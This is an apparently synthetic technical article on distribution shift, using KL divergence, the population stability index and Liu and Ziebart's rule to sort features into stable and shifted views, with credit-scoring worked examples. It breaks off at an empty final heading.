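# Sorting features into stable and shifted by the KL divergence between training and test marginals

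## Distribution shift, marginals and KL divergence

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a predictive model and the data to which the model is later applied. For example, a hospital may fit a model to its own patients and pass it to another hospital, or a bank may fit one to last year's loan applicants and apply it to this year's. The shift can reduce a model's accuracy a lot or very little, depending on what has changed. Often some inputs look quite different in the new data while others look much the same, which raises the question of which inputs are still reliable for prediction. A common method is to compare each input's distribution in the old and new data, summarize the difference as one number based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and treat the input as stable if the number is small.

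### Training and test distributions

Credit scoring is a convenient example. A scorecard is a model, usually a logistic regression, that turns facts about a loan applicant into an estimated probability of default. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) simulates a scorecard with ten inputs, including the number of credit enquiries, the number of credit cards with other providers, the total amount outstanding, the application method, and whether the applicant is already a customer. The label is whether the customer defaults, which usually means missing three payments in twelve months.

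The training distribution, P_train, is the distribution behind the past applicants whose outcomes the bank knows. The test distribution, P_test, is the distribution behind the applicants it scores now. ("Test" does not refer here to a portion of the old data that the modeller held back.)

Here x denotes all the inputs of one applicant and y the label. The joint distribution of the inputs, P(x), covers every combination of their values, including how they depend on each other. A marginal is the distribution of one input, or one group of inputs, found by summing the joint distribution over all the other inputs. In the simulated training population, 80% of applicants are existing customers and 50% hold at least one card with another provider. These are marginals, and the joint distribution also fixes the share of applicants in both groups. A conditional distribution describes one quantity among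 cases where others have given values. The scorecard's target is the conditional P(y|x), the probability of default among applicants with a particular set of inputs.

Labels often arrive later than inputs. A bank that takes on 100 customers with an average one-year default probability of 5% expects five defaults, but it must wait a year to count them. It knows the inputs on the day of application, so any earlier check on the scorecard must use labelled training data and unlabelled test data. In medicine, labels may be delayed because a diagnosis needs a biopsy or years of follow-up. Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics* that when labels from the test distribution are scarce, adapting a model typically requires assumptions about how the two distributions are related.

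### Covariate shift and concept shift

Most of these assumptions start from a factorisation. The joint distribution of inputs and label always splits into two parts,

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x),

and either part can change between training and test. Under covariate shift only the first does. Liu and Ziebart (2017), in *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views*, write it as

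P_train(x, y) = P_train(x) P(y|x)

P_test(x, y) = P_test(x) P(y|x),

with the same P(y|x) in both lines. A bank that starts to advertise online may attract applicants with fewer enquiries and smaller debts. If an applicant with any given profile remains as likely to default as before, that is covariate shift.

Under concept shift, P(y|x) changes. For example, if interest rates rise, applicants with the same profile as last year's may default more often. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, note that this can happen whether or not the distribution of the inputs also changes. They call it "semantic shift", a term they also apply to the appearance of new classes. When a scorecard predicts five defaults in a hundred and the bank later counts many more, du Pisanie and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Either the risk attached to given attributes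 has changed, or the mix of attributes has. Their stability checks address only changes in the mix.

Concept shift can come from the way people enter the sample, even when nothing in the world has changed. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (Federici, Tomioka and Forré, 2021) gives a medical example in which the task is to predict cholesterol from blood pressure, and complaints of chest pain influence which patients enter the training data. A model that fits this sample well overestimates cholesterol at every blood pressure, because the selection has changed the relation between the two.

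Changes in measurement can shift both the marginal and the conditional at once. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a new credit provider entering the market and scoring the whole population for marketing, which adds one enquiry to everybody's record. Nobody's credit risk changes, but the marginal of the enquiries input shifts. The conditional shifts too, because an applicant with three recorded enquiries now carries the risk that used to go with two.

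Importance weighting, a standard correction for covariate shift, multiplies the loss on each training example by the density ratio P_test(x)/P_train(x), which measures how much more common x is in the test distribution than in training. In one of the loan simulations, the share of applicants with no enquiries rises from 30% to 40%, a ratio of 1.33, and the share with two enquiries falls from 20% to 10%, a ratio of 0.5. The weights use the ratio for all the inputs together, so that the weighted training applicants represent the test applicants. With unlimited training data, minimising the weighted loss also minimises the loss on the test distribution, provided that every combination of input values possible in the test distribution is also possible in training. Liu and Ziebart stress that with limited data, a few examples can receive enormous weights, and the fitted model then depends on a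 handful of applicants or even on one. They find the problem worst when there are many inputs, which is one reason to identify the inputs that need no correction.

### KL divergence

KL divergence condenses a density ratio into a single number. For two distributions P and Q over the same bins, with probabilities p_i and q_i, it is

KL(P||Q) = Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i).

For continuous inputs, an integral over the two densities replaces the sum. The KL divergence is the average, over observations drawn from P, of the log of the ratio of an observation's probability under P to its probability under Q. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, who introduced it in 1951, described it as the mean information per observation for discriminating between the two distributions. If this year's applicants closely resemble last year's, a typical application form is almost equally probable in either year, and the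 divergence is close to zero. It is never negative, and it equals zero only when P and Q are the same distribution. All figures below use natural logarithms; base 2 would make each of them 1.44 times as large.

The order of P and Q matters. For the enquiries input, KL(P_train||P_test) is 0.052 and KL(P_test||P_train) is 0.046, because the first gives more weight to values that were common in training and the second to values that are common in the test data. The gap is small here, but Rojas and Logachov (2024) warn in *Central Limit Theorem on Symmetric Kullback–Leibler (KL) Divergence* that the two directions can differ significantly.

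The two directions of KL divergence differ most when one distribution puts no mass where the other puts some. The simulated bank receives applications at a branch, online, by phone and through marketing calls. Suppose it adds an app, which brings in 1% of the new applications while the other channels shrink in proportion. The app has probability 0.01 in the test distribution and zero in training, so KL(P_test||P_train) contains the term 0.01 log(0.01/0) and is infinite, as it would be however few applicants used the app. In the opposite direction the app contributes nothing, since no training applicant used it, and KL(P_train||P_test) is −log 0.99, or about 0.01. Importance weighting fails in the same case, because no reweighting of the old applicants can represent people who came through a channel that did not exist.

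KL divergence also follows the factorisation into inputs and labels. Polo and colleagues use the identity

KL(x, y) = KL(x) + KL(y|x),

where each term compares the test distribution with the training distribution and the last is an average over test inputs. Federici and colleagues derive a parallel split, using mutual information, and identify its two parts with covariate shift and concept shift. Inputs without labels allow an estimate of KL(x) only.

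### The symmetrised form and the population stability index

Someone who wants a single figure that does not depend on the order can add the two directions:

J = KL(P||Q) + KL(Q||P).

This is the symmetrised KL divergence, also known as the Jeffreys divergence. On bins it takes a compact form. The second sum, Σ q_i log(q_i / p_i), equals −Σ q_i log(p_i / q_i), so the two combine into

J = Σ (p_i − q_i) log(p_i / q_i).

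Credit analysts know this expression as the population stability index, or PSI. Sudjianto and Burakov (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling*, go through the same algebra. Every term is zero or positive, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, and so a rise in one bin cannot cancel a fall in another. The enquiries input shows the arithmetic, with test shares as p and training shares as q:

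| Enquiries | Training share | Test share | Density ratio | Contribution to J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 40% | 1.33 | 0.029 |
| One | 25% | 25% | 1 | 0 |
| Two | 20% | 10% | 0.5 | 0.069 |
| Three | 15% | 15% | 1 | 0 |
| Four | 5% | 5% | 1 | 0 |
| Five or more | 5% | 5% | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | 0.098 |

One bin has fallen from 20% to 10% and another has risen from 30% to 40%. Both changed by ten percentage points, but the first contributes more than twice as much as the second because the logarithm depends on relative change, and the first bin halved while the second grew by a third.

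J is defined on the two underlying distributions, whereas the PSI is calculated from the proportions an analyst observes. In *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues (2023) describe the PSI as a consistent estimator of J, meaning that it converges to J as the sample grows. They trace the index's name to a 1994 book on credit scoring by Lewis. In the simulation of 10,000 customers by du Pisanie and colleagues, the PSI for the enquiries input was 0.0952, compared with the 0.098 implied by the specified proportions. The PSI for the total amount outstanding was infinite, although they had not changed its distribution, because the bin for very large balances was empty in the training sample and held a few customers in the test sample.

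The index is now also used outside banking. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, defines it as the sum of the two KL divergences. It cites the index's use to compare training and test sets of HIV data and to track cancer data over time.

The same formula has another use in credit scoring, and the two uses are easy to confuse. Analysts apply it to customers who repaid and customers who defaulted, instead of to training and test data, and call the result the "information value". They use it to judge how well an input separates good risks from bad ones. Sudjianto and Burakov prove that the two formulas are identical. A high information value is welcome because it marks a useful predictor, whereas a high PSI is a warning of distribution shift.

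When an infinite KL divergence would cause problems, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is an alternative. It is the average of the KL divergences of P and Q from their midpoint (P + Q)/2. It never exceeds log 2, and its square root is a metric.

### Two small cases

Take first a yes/no input: whether the applicant holds any card with another provider. In training the answer is yes for 50% of applicants. If it becomes yes for 60%, then

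J = (0.6 − 0.5) log(0.6/0.5) + (0.4 − 0.5) log(0.4/0.5) = 0.018 + 0.022,

or about 0.041. Each direction contributes roughly half of that.

For a continuous input, suppose that P and Q are normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and with means that lie d standard deviations apart. The log of the density ratio at a point x is

[(x − μ_Q)² − (x − μ_P)²] / 2σ².

Averaged over draws from P, the second square comes to σ² and the first to σ² + d²σ². The difference is d²σ², and dividing by 2σ² leaves

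KL(P||Q) = d²/2.

The calculation gives the same result in the other direction, so J = d². *Modeling biological networks* (2021) gives the general formula for multivariate normals, which reduces to this when there is one variable and the two covariance matrices are equal. When the matrices differ, the formula has further terms for the change in spread, so the divergence can be positive even if the mean has not moved.

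The total amount outstanding fits the equal-variance case because du Pisanie and colleagues draw its logarithm from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. If every applicant's debt grew by 22%, the logarithms would all rise by 0.2 and J would be 0.04, almost the same as for the yes/no input. Taking logarithms does not affect J, because KL divergence stays the same when an input's values are relabelled one-to-one. J grows with the square of the shift, so it rises slowly at first and then quickly. A shift of half a standard deviation gives 0.25, and a shift of a full standard deviation gives 1.

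### From a small divergence to an assumption about prediction

A figure like 0.04 measures how far one input's distribution has moved, but its users generally want to know whether they can still rely on what they learned about that input from the training data. Banks compute the PSI to judge, before any defaults come in, whether a scorecard still represents their customers. Liu and Ziebart apply the idea to single inputs inside a classifier. They estimate each input's distribution in the training and the test data and compute a symmetrised KL divergence between the two. If the result is below 0.1, they regard the distributions as similar enough to assume that the input generalises from training to test, and the classifier relies on that input more confidently than on the others.

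## The rule: one divergence and one cut-off per feature

Liu and Ziebart describe this sorting step in half a page at the end of their 2017 supplement. Liu had spoken about classification with several feature views a year earlier, in a NeurIPS workshop talk titled *Robust Covariate Shift Classification Using Multiple Feature Views* (Liu, 2016). A view is a feature, or a group of features, that the method treats as a unit. For four small datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection used in machine-learning research, Liu and Ziebart apply the following rule:

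1. Treat each feature as a view, v.
2. Estimate the marginal distribution of v in the training inputs, P_train(x_v), and in the test inputs, P_test(x_v).
3. Compute a two-way KL divergence, K, between the two estimates.
4. If K is below 0.1, put v in the set of generalised views, V_g. Otherwise put it in the set of non-generalised views, V_o.

V_g contains the stable features and V_o the shifted ones. The rule needs no labels and classifies each feature separately. It classifies 6 features in the smallest of the four datasets and 57 in the largest, a collection of spam emails. Liu and Ziebart estimate each marginal from little data, drawing only 100 training and 100 test examples at a time.

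Liu and Ziebart sort differently in another experiment, on documents that exist in several languages. Each language is a view, compressed to 100 numbers per document. The classifier might train on English and French versions and then be tested on German and French ones. They estimate the densities for both views and pick the one that is similar in training and test, without giving a numerical cut-off. They add that expert knowledge could also guide the choice in practice. For example, a bank that knows a new credit provider has added one enquiry to everybody's record could class the number of enquiries as shifted without computing anything.

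### The printed formula

The supplement gives K as

K = Σ P_train(x_v) log[P_train(x_v) / P_test(x_v)] + Σ P_test(x_v) log[P_test(x_v) / P_train(x_v)],

where the first sum runs over the training examples and the second over the test examples. It looks like J, the symmetrised KL divergence. But J on bins counts each possible value once, and the probability in front of the logarithm gives common values their greater weight. A sum over examples already includes common values many times, so multiplying by the density weights them twice. The usual estimate from samples leaves out that factor and takes an average. With n training and m test examples, it is

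(1/n) Σ log[P_train(x_v) / P_test(x_v)] + (1/m) Σ log[P_test(x_v) / P_train(x_v)].

The yes/no input from the credit example shows how much this matters. Suppose that 50 of 100 training applicants hold a card with another provider, and 60 of 100 test applicants do. The averages come to 0.041, the value of J found earlier. The printed formula gives

50 × 0.5 × log(0.5/0.6) + 50 × 0.5 × log(0.5/0.4) = 1.02

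for the training applicants and

60 × 0.6 × log(0.6/0.5) + 40 × 0.4 × log(0.4/0.5) = 2.99

for the test applicants, or about 4.0 in total. Larger samples with the same proportions make it larger still:

| Applicants in each sample | Average log ratios | Printed formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.041 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.041 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.041 | 40 |

The shift is identical in every row. A cut-off of 0.1 therefore has no fixed meaning if K is the literal sum.

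Continuous features add a dependence on units, because a density is a probability per unit of measurement. For two normal distributions with standard deviation σ and means d standard deviations apart, the printed formula with n examples in each sample comes on average to

n d² / (2σ√π),

or roughly 0.28 nJ/σ. Rescaling a feature so that its standard deviation halves would double K, although J would not change. Liu and Ziebart scale all features to lie between 0 and 1. With σ = 0.2 and 100 examples in each sample, K would reach 0.1 at a shift of less than 3% of a standard deviation. Chance alone typically separates the means of two such samples by about 14% of a standard deviation, so hardly any feature would pass.

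Some features evidently did pass. If all had failed, the classifier would have reduced to an older version without views, and the two would have had similar losses, but their average losses on the Vertebral dataset were 0.577 and 0.830. Liu and Ziebart may have normalised the densities, or their estimates may have been so smooth that the ratios stayed close to 1.

Dividing each density by its total over the examples in the sum would stop K from growing with the sample size. For the card input, K would then be about 0.039 at any of the sample sizes above. Even then, K does not generally equal J. For the two normal distributions, K tends to d²/2 as the samples grow, which is half of J, so a cut-off of 0.1 would admit shifts of up to 0.45 standard deviations instead of 0.32.

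Liu and Ziebart also do not specify which density estimate they use in K, writing in the supplement only that the comparison follows "density estimation". Elsewhere in the paper, they fit a logistic regression to tell training examples from test examples and convert its predicted odds into a density ratio. That gives the logarithm in K but not the density in front of it. Either they used another estimator for the marginals and did not report its bins or bandwidth, or they computed something other than the printed sum. Logistic regression would be enough to compute the average of log ratios, which needs only the density ratio.

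The paper gives no reason for choosing 0.1 and reports no results with any other value. Credit analysts use 0.1 as the lower cut-off for the PSI, but the paper cites no work on credit scoring. Its experiments compare the complete classifier with three alternatives, so we can't tell from the results how much of the classifier's performance depends on the cut-off. The most sensible reading is that K is meant to estimate J, because 0.1 then refers to the same amount of shift whatever the sample size or units.

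### Related methods

Two methods that predate Liu and Ziebart's, from 2007 and 2011, also separate features by how far they have shifted, as does another from 2018. All three were designed for domain adaptation, the problem of adapting a model to data from a different source than its training data, and they measure shift with something other than KL divergence.

In *Domain Adaptation of Conditional Probability Models Via Feature Subsetting*, Satpal and Sarawagi (2007) worked on extracting names and titles from text. A typical task was to train on labelled citations from one collection and find the author names in another, unlabelled collection. Their model, a conditional random field, labels each word of a text in sequence, using features such as whether the word starts with a capital letter.

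They compare each feature's mean in the two collections. The features depend on labels as well as words, and the target collection has no labels, so they use the model's predicted probabilities instead. Their standard distance is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two means.

They begin with a selection problem: choose a subset of features, and weights for them, that fit the training data as well as possible while the total distance of the chosen features stays below a limit. The number of subsets doubles with every added feature, which makes an exact search impractical. They therefore let every feature stay and maximise

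log-likelihood − λ Σ |w_k|^γ d_k,

where w_k is the weight of feature k, d_k its distance, λ the strength of the penalty and γ either 1 or 2. The further a feature has moved, the more its weight costs. The distances themselves depend on the model's predictions, so the method alternates between fitting the weights and recomputing the distances. Two or three rounds brought most of the benefit.

F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale to 100, rose on the target text in all seven tasks, though by very different amounts. It rose from 26.0 to 68.6 in the transfer from Cora citations to Citeseer citations, but only from 40.9 to 41.9 in the transfer from news articles to Citeseer. The clearest case was a test collection printed entirely in capitals, where F1 for titles rose from 41.8 to 90.1. The weights on capitalisation features fell almost to zero, and the model relied instead on punctuation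 features, which had not changed.

Satpal and Sarawagi also tried distances based on the inputs alone, which is closer to comparing marginals. Their results were mixed, although they conclude that this does significantly worse in almost all cases. F1 was lower than with the standard method on four tasks, practically equal on two and higher on one (76.2 against 68.6). The largest loss came on a task where the input-only penalty scored 27.6, below both the standard method (62.7) and the unadapted model (30.7).

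The distance function mattered at least as much. Replacing the squared difference between the logarithms of the means with the squared difference between the means themselves lowered F1 on the capitals task from 90.1 to 46.0. Many text features are rare, and for a rare feature even a large relative change is small in absolute terms. KL divergence also uses ratios, but it weights each log ratio by a probability, so rare values affect it less than they affect the squared log difference.

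In *Feature Selection for Transfer Learning*, Uguroglu and Carbonell (2011) try to identify "variant" and "invariant" features, a division close to shifted and stable. They use maximum mean discrepancy, which transforms both samples with a kernel function and measures the distance between their averages. A linear kernel compares only the ordinary means, while other kernels can also detect differences in shape. They find a weight for each feature by solving a convex optimisation problem, so the search cannot get stuck in a merely local optimum. They report that their method outperformed other transfer methods on synthetic and benchmark data.

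A version of their method is available in Adapt, a Python library for domain adaptation. It scores every feature and removes those above a threshold. By default, it places the threshold at the largest gap between the ranked scores. This avoids a fixed number like 0.1, but whether a feature is kept then depends on the other features in the dataset. Even if every feature has barely moved, there will be a largest gap, so the default can still remove some.

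*Feature Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation using Optimal Transport* (Gautheron, Redko and Lartizien, 2018) ranks the features and leaves the user to choose the cut-off. Optimal transport turns one distribution into another by moving probability mass at the lowest total cost. The method first uses it to match training examples with similar test examples. Each feature then has two lists of values, one across the training examples and one across their matches. A second transport problem moves mass from the training lists to the test lists. If a feature has hardly changed, most of its mass should go to its own counterpart, and if it has changed a lot, the mass spreads over other features. The method ranks features by the share of their mass that goes to their own counterpart.

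This score depends on more than the feature's marginal, because examples are matched on all the features. Two features with the same change in their marginals can therefore receive different ranks.

Gautheron and colleagues tested the ranking on photographs from four sources, such as Amazon product images and webcam pictures, described by 4,096 neural-network features. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image reached 79.2% accuracy with the 512 features most similar between training and test data, compared with 74.4% with all the features and 26.7% with the 512 least similar. They also tested it on prostate scans from two types of MRI scanner, with 95 features for each point in the image. With all 95 features, a classifier trained on one scanner had an area under the ROC curve of 50% on the other, no better than chance. Selecting features raised this to 80%, and adding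 back the three most shifted features lowered it sharply.

In another test on the photographs, with features from a different network, they first applied an algorithm that moves the training examples towards the test distribution. Their selected features then did no better than a random subset, and they suggest that the algorithm had already dealt with the shift. Removing features still saved time. For one slow adaptation method, CORAL, keeping half of the 4,096 features cut the total computing time from 29,930 to 3,996 seconds, with no loss of accuracy.

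### Hard sorting and graded penalties

With a cut-off, a small difference in the data can change a feature's label. For the card input, 50 of 100 training applicants answered yes. If 65 of 100 test applicants say yes, J is 0.093 and the feature is stable. If 66 do, J is 0.106 and the feature is shifted, so one applicant changes how the model treats it. In a penalty of Satpal and Sarawagi's form, with J as the distance, the same applicant would increase the penalty on a given weight by about 14%.

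A penalty also accounts for how useful a feature is. A moderately shifted input can keep a large weight if it improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty, whereas a rule based on K alone would group it with an equally shifted input of no predictive value. However, someone has to choose λ, and it is hard to judge that choice without labels from the test distribution. Satpal and Sarawagi's default of 1 is no better justified than a cut-off of 0.1, although an error in λ changes all the weights gradually, while an error in the cut-off moves only some features from one group to the other.

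The two approaches overlap in practice, because with γ = 1 the penalty can push weights to exactly zero and so remove features, while γ = 2 generally only shrinks them. Satpal and Sarawagi favour γ = 1 and say that it performs much better, but in their results γ = 2 scored higher on five of the seven tasks, mostly by small margins. On the capitals task, γ = 2 scored far lower, at 77.3 against 90.1. A plausible explanation is that removal helps when a few features have become useless, as capitalisation had there, and matters less when many features have shifted slightly, but seven text tasks are too few to settle this.

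Liu and Ziebart's rule sorts features with a hard cut-off, but its effects are milder than those of the selection methods of 2011 and 2018. A feature whose divergence exceeds 0.1 loses some influence on the prediction but remains available, so a false alarm does less harm than it would if the feature were deleted.

### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still select features by how much they shift, though the recent examples use measures other than a symmetrised KL divergence with a cut-off of 0.1. In *Wasserstein Distances Made Explainable*, Naumann, Kauffmann and Montavon (2025) use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass must move, at minimum, to turn one distribution into another. They split this distance into contributions from each feature that add up to the whole. To select features, they divide each contribution by a power of the feature's standard deviation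 and remove the features with the highest scores first. This protects features that vary a lot within each source, which they assume carry useful information.

Naumann and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment of Gautheron and colleagues with six sets of neural-network features. Accuracy rose as soon as they removed the features with the highest scores, and their method did best on the raw data. The older ranking was more competitive after they standardised each source separately, which removes differences in mean and spread between sources. Part of their comparison uses each method's highest accuracy at any stage of removal. Finding that stage requires test labels, which a user of the method would not have, so these figures show what a ranking can achieve with a well-chosen cut-off, but not how to choose one.

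*Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (Michel, Khan and colleagues, 2026) selects features for detecting attacks in network traffic before training any model. Its stability score combines the change from each period to the next with the accumulated change since the start, because a feature that drifts slowly in one direction can look stable between neighbouring periods. At the last test interval, the selected features scored 0.6025 on the paper's measure of lasting detection performance, against 0.3831 for the basic traffic features. But the candidates for selection included new features derived from the network's connection patterns, and one group of these scored 0.5230 without the selection. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the new features.

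Per-feature rules with a cut-off near 0.1 are easier to find in monitoring, which produces a warning but leaves the model unchanged. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), includes a short program that sorts each feature's values into 30 bins, computes KL(P_train||P_test) and reports drift if the result is above 0.10. This is close to Liu and Ziebart's rule but uses only one direction of the divergence. For the card input it would give 0.020 instead of 0.041, so the same cut-off permits roughly twice as much shift. *Harbormaster* (2026), a system for detecting unusual ship movements, reports drift when a feature's PSI is at least 0.25. If the PSI is between 0.1 and 0.25, it reports drift only if a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the two cumulative distributions, also finds a significant difference.

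Other recent work leaves more to the analyst. *CredWise* (2026), a system for assessing credit risk, compares each input's distribution in loans from 2007–2016 with its distribution in loans from 2017 and 2018, and uses the PSI as context for interpreting the model's performance. *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* (2025) plots how strongly individual features drift, by default the five that drift most, to help users judge whether a set of features suits their model. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) has the user choose an acceptable false-alarm rate and a desired chance of detecting real drift, usually 80%, then calculates how many observations the comparison needs.

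## What the predictor does with stable and shifted features

Liu and Ziebart's classifier multiplies each feature's contribution to a prediction by a density ratio. For a feature classed as stable, it uses the ratio for that feature alone, and for a feature classed as shifted, it uses the ratio for all the features together. Both ratios come from a game that *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias* (Liu and Ziebart, 2014) introduced without sorting features.

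### A game against the worst labels

One player chooses the predictions, P̂(y|x), and wants a low log loss on the test distribution. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a prediction gave to the true label. The other player, the adversary, chooses how labels depend on inputs, Q(y|x), and wants a high loss. The game is

min over P̂, max over Q, of E[−log P̂(y|x)], with x from P_test and y from Q(y|x).

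An unconstrained adversary would make every label a coin flip. The training data prevent this because the adversary can choose only a Q that, when applied to the training inputs, reproduces the observed averages of the feature statistics φ(x, y). For a scorecard, these averages could be the share of past applicants who defaulted and the share who both defaulted and held a card with another provider.

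Under log loss, the best choice for both players is the same distribution. It is the most uncertain one on the test inputs that still agrees with the training averages, and it has the form

P̂(y|x) ∝ exp( [P_train(x)/P_test(x)] θ·φ(x, y) ),

where θ holds one parameter per statistic. If the ratio were 1 everywhere, this would be logistic regression. The ratio appears because the loss at x counts in proportion to P_test(x), while the constraint at x counts in proportion to P_train(x). Where an input is common in the test data and rare in training, uncertain labels raise the loss a lot and barely disturb the training averages.

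For a yes/no label, the ratio multiplies the log-odds. If an applicant's predicted default probability is 5% at a ratio of 1, the same θ gives 19% at a ratio of 0.5 and 43% at a ratio of 0.1. At a ratio of zero, the prediction is 50%, whatever the default rate in training. The cautious prediction is therefore uniform, which greatly overstates the risk of a rare event like default.

Fitting θ requires no test labels. The gradient is the difference between the observed training averages and the averages that the current predictions imply on the training inputs, so labelled training data and the density ratio are enough to compute it.

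### Two extreme assumptions

The game above assumes that the training statistics hold only on the training distribution. In 2017, Liu and Ziebart generalised it by letting the user choose another input distribution, the generalisation distribution P_gen, on which the statistics are assumed to hold. The averages then weight each training example by P_gen(x)/P_train(x), and the ratio in the exponent becomes P_gen(x)/P_test(x).

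Setting P_gen = P_train recovers the cautious classifier of 2014, whose predictions are nearly uniform wherever training data are sparse. Setting P_gen = P_test makes the ratio in the exponent 1 and weights the training examples by P_test(x)/P_train(x), which is importance weighting. In a synthetic example with two inputs and 5% label noise, Liu and Ziebart widened P_gen in steps from P_train to P_test. The test loss fell at first, then rose at full importance weighting, where the classifier was confident almost everywhere.

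Neither extreme is best on every dataset. Liu and Ziebart compared them in 2014 on four yes/no tasks, with 50 biased training samples for each. They measured log loss in base 2, so a uniform prediction has a loss of 1. The cautious classifier's loss was below 1 on all four tasks. Logistic regression and importance weighting had losses significantly above 1 on three tasks, but they predicted better than the cautious classifier on the fourth, a dataset of nursery-school applications.

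Both extremes get worse as features accumulate. Suppose that 57 independent, normally distributed features each shift by 0.2 standard deviations. Each has a J of 0.04 and would pass a cut-off of 0.1, but the divergences add up to 2.28. The joint ratio P_train(x)/P_test(x) then has a median of 0.32 over test cases, so the cautious classifier cuts a typical case's log-odds by two thirds even though every feature is classed as stable. The ratio averages 1, so some cases must lie far above 1. About one in forty has a ratio over 6, and the cautious classifier is far too confident about these cases.

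Importance weighting also has trouble with this shift. Its finite-sample guarantees require the average of P_test(x)/P_train(x) over test inputs to be finite. Rezaei, Liu and colleagues (2020) write in *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift* that two normal distributions with equal variances and slightly different means already violate this condition. This is wrong, because the average is exp(d²) when the means are d standard deviations apart, which is finite. For normal distributions, the average becomes infinite once the test variance is at least twice the training variance. But a finite average can still be large. Dividing the number of training examples by it gives the effective sample size, the number of unweighted examples that would be about as informative. For the 57 features, 100 weighted examples have an effective sample size of about 10.

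### A density ratio for each view

The view-based classifier chooses a generalisation distribution between the extremes, and a different one for each stable view. For view v, with x_v for its value and x_-v for all the other inputs, it is

P_gen(x) = P_train(x_v) P_test(x_-v|x_v).

The view keeps its training marginal, and everything else follows the test distribution. Dividing by P_test(x) = P_test(x_v) P_test(x_-v|x_v) cancels the conditional part and leaves P_train(x_v)/P_test(x_v). For shifted views, P_gen remains P_train. This gives Liu and Ziebart's Theorem 2, in which the predicted probability of y is proportional to the exponential of

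Σ [P_train(x_v)/P_test(x_v)] θ_v·φ_v(x_v, y), summed over the stable views,

plus

[P_train(x)/P_test(x)] Σ θ_v·φ_v(x_v, y), summed over the shifted views.

For example, a scorecard might have two independent inputs, whether an applicant holds a card with another provider and whether they are an existing customer. Half the applicants hold such a card in both training and test data, so this input is stable. The share of existing customers falls from 80% in training to 40% in test, which gives a J of 0.72, so this input is shifted. The joint ratio of training to test probability is 2 for existing customers and 1/3 for new ones. If the card input entered with the joint ratio, its influence would fall to a third for every new customer, even though the share of applicants with cards has not changed. As a stable view, it enters with a ratio of 1 instead.

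The classifier also has to adjust the training statistics of a stable view. The weight on each example is

P_gen(x)/P_train(x) = P_test(x_-v|x_v)/P_train(x_-v|x_v).

For the card input, the weight is 0.5 for existing customers and 3 for new ones. Suppose 2% of existing customers and 8% of new customers who hold cards default. The default rate among card holders is then 3.2% in the training data. Weighting raises it to 5.6%, the correct rate for the test population.

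### Why the criterion is a marginal divergence

Liu and Ziebart do not derive their criterion, but their choice of P_gen supplies a reason for it. The identity that splits KL divergence between inputs and labels, known as the chain rule, also splits it between x_v and x_-v. One term compares the marginals of x_v and the other the conditionals of x_-v given x_v. P_gen and P_test have the same conditional, so the second term vanishes and

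KL(P_gen||P_test) = KL(P_train(x_v)||P_test(x_v)).

The same holds with the order reversed, and adding the two directions gives J for the marginals of the view. A small marginal divergence therefore means that P_gen is close to P_test. The view's statistics then hold approximately for the actual test population, so the predictor can rely on the view almost fully.

The rest of the shift does not disappear. The chain rule for the overall shift is

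KL(P_test||P_train) = KL(P_test(x_v)||P_train(x_v)) + average KL(P_test(x_-v|x_v)||P_train(x_-v|x_v)),

with the average taken over test values of x_v. The last term describes what the weights have to correct. For a given overall shift, it is largest for the features whose own marginals have moved least, so the most stable features need the most demanding weights. In the scorecard example, the weights on the card statistics reduce 100 training examples to an effective 50. With the 57 slightly shifted features, each view's weights must correct for the other 56, and 100 examples are worth about 11, hardly better than the 10 under full importance weighting. The criterion measures how much caution remains in a view's ratio, but not how noisy its weights are.

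This justification does not cover simpler uses of the sorting. An analyst might drop the shifted features and fit an ordinary model to the stable ones. In the example, that model would learn a default rate of 3.2% for card holders and apply it to a population where the rate is 5.6%. The model estimates P(y|x_v), which averages P(y|x) over the other inputs, so P(y|x_v) can change with their distribution even if P(y|x) stays the same. Keeping all the features but omitting the weights has the same problem, because the card statistics then describe a population in which most card holders are existing customers.

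### What a wrong verdict costs

If the rule wrongly classifies a feature as stable, the predictor usually becomes overconfident. The joint ratio leaves the feature out, and the predictor relies on weighted statistics that may come from only a few training examples. The feature's own ratio still gives some protection. With accurate densities, a feature that has shifted a long way gets a low ratio wherever its test values were rare in training, even if it is in the wrong group. But the error that keeps a shift from showing up in the criterion can also keep it from showing up in the ratio. For instance, if an estimator detects only changes in the mean, neither the criterion nor the ratio will reflect a change in spread.

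Wrongly declaring a feature shifted mostly makes the predictor needlessly uncertain. In the example, a new customer's joint ratio of 1/3 would turn a 5% default probability into 27% with the same θ. An existing customer's ratio of 2 would turn the same 5% into 0.3%, so the error can also make the predictor overconfident.

The size of either drawback depends on the other features. If the conditional distribution of x_-v given x_v has not changed, the joint ratio equals the view's own ratio and the weights all equal 1, so it doesn't matter whether v is called stable or shifted. This is true of the existing-customer input in the example. For the card input, the choice matters a great deal because the shift is elsewhere.

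Log loss penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence unequally. Suppose a yes/no classifier is right three times out of four. Its average loss is 0.81 bits if it predicts with 75% confidence, 1 bit if its predictions are uniform, 1.14 bits at 95% confidence and 1.67 bits at 99%. Underconfidence can raise the average loss to at most 1 bit, whereas overconfidence can raise it without limit. This favours a strict cut-off on the KL divergence under log loss, though the two errors may matter differently in an application that needs a decision for every applicant.

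### Estimated densities and the error bound

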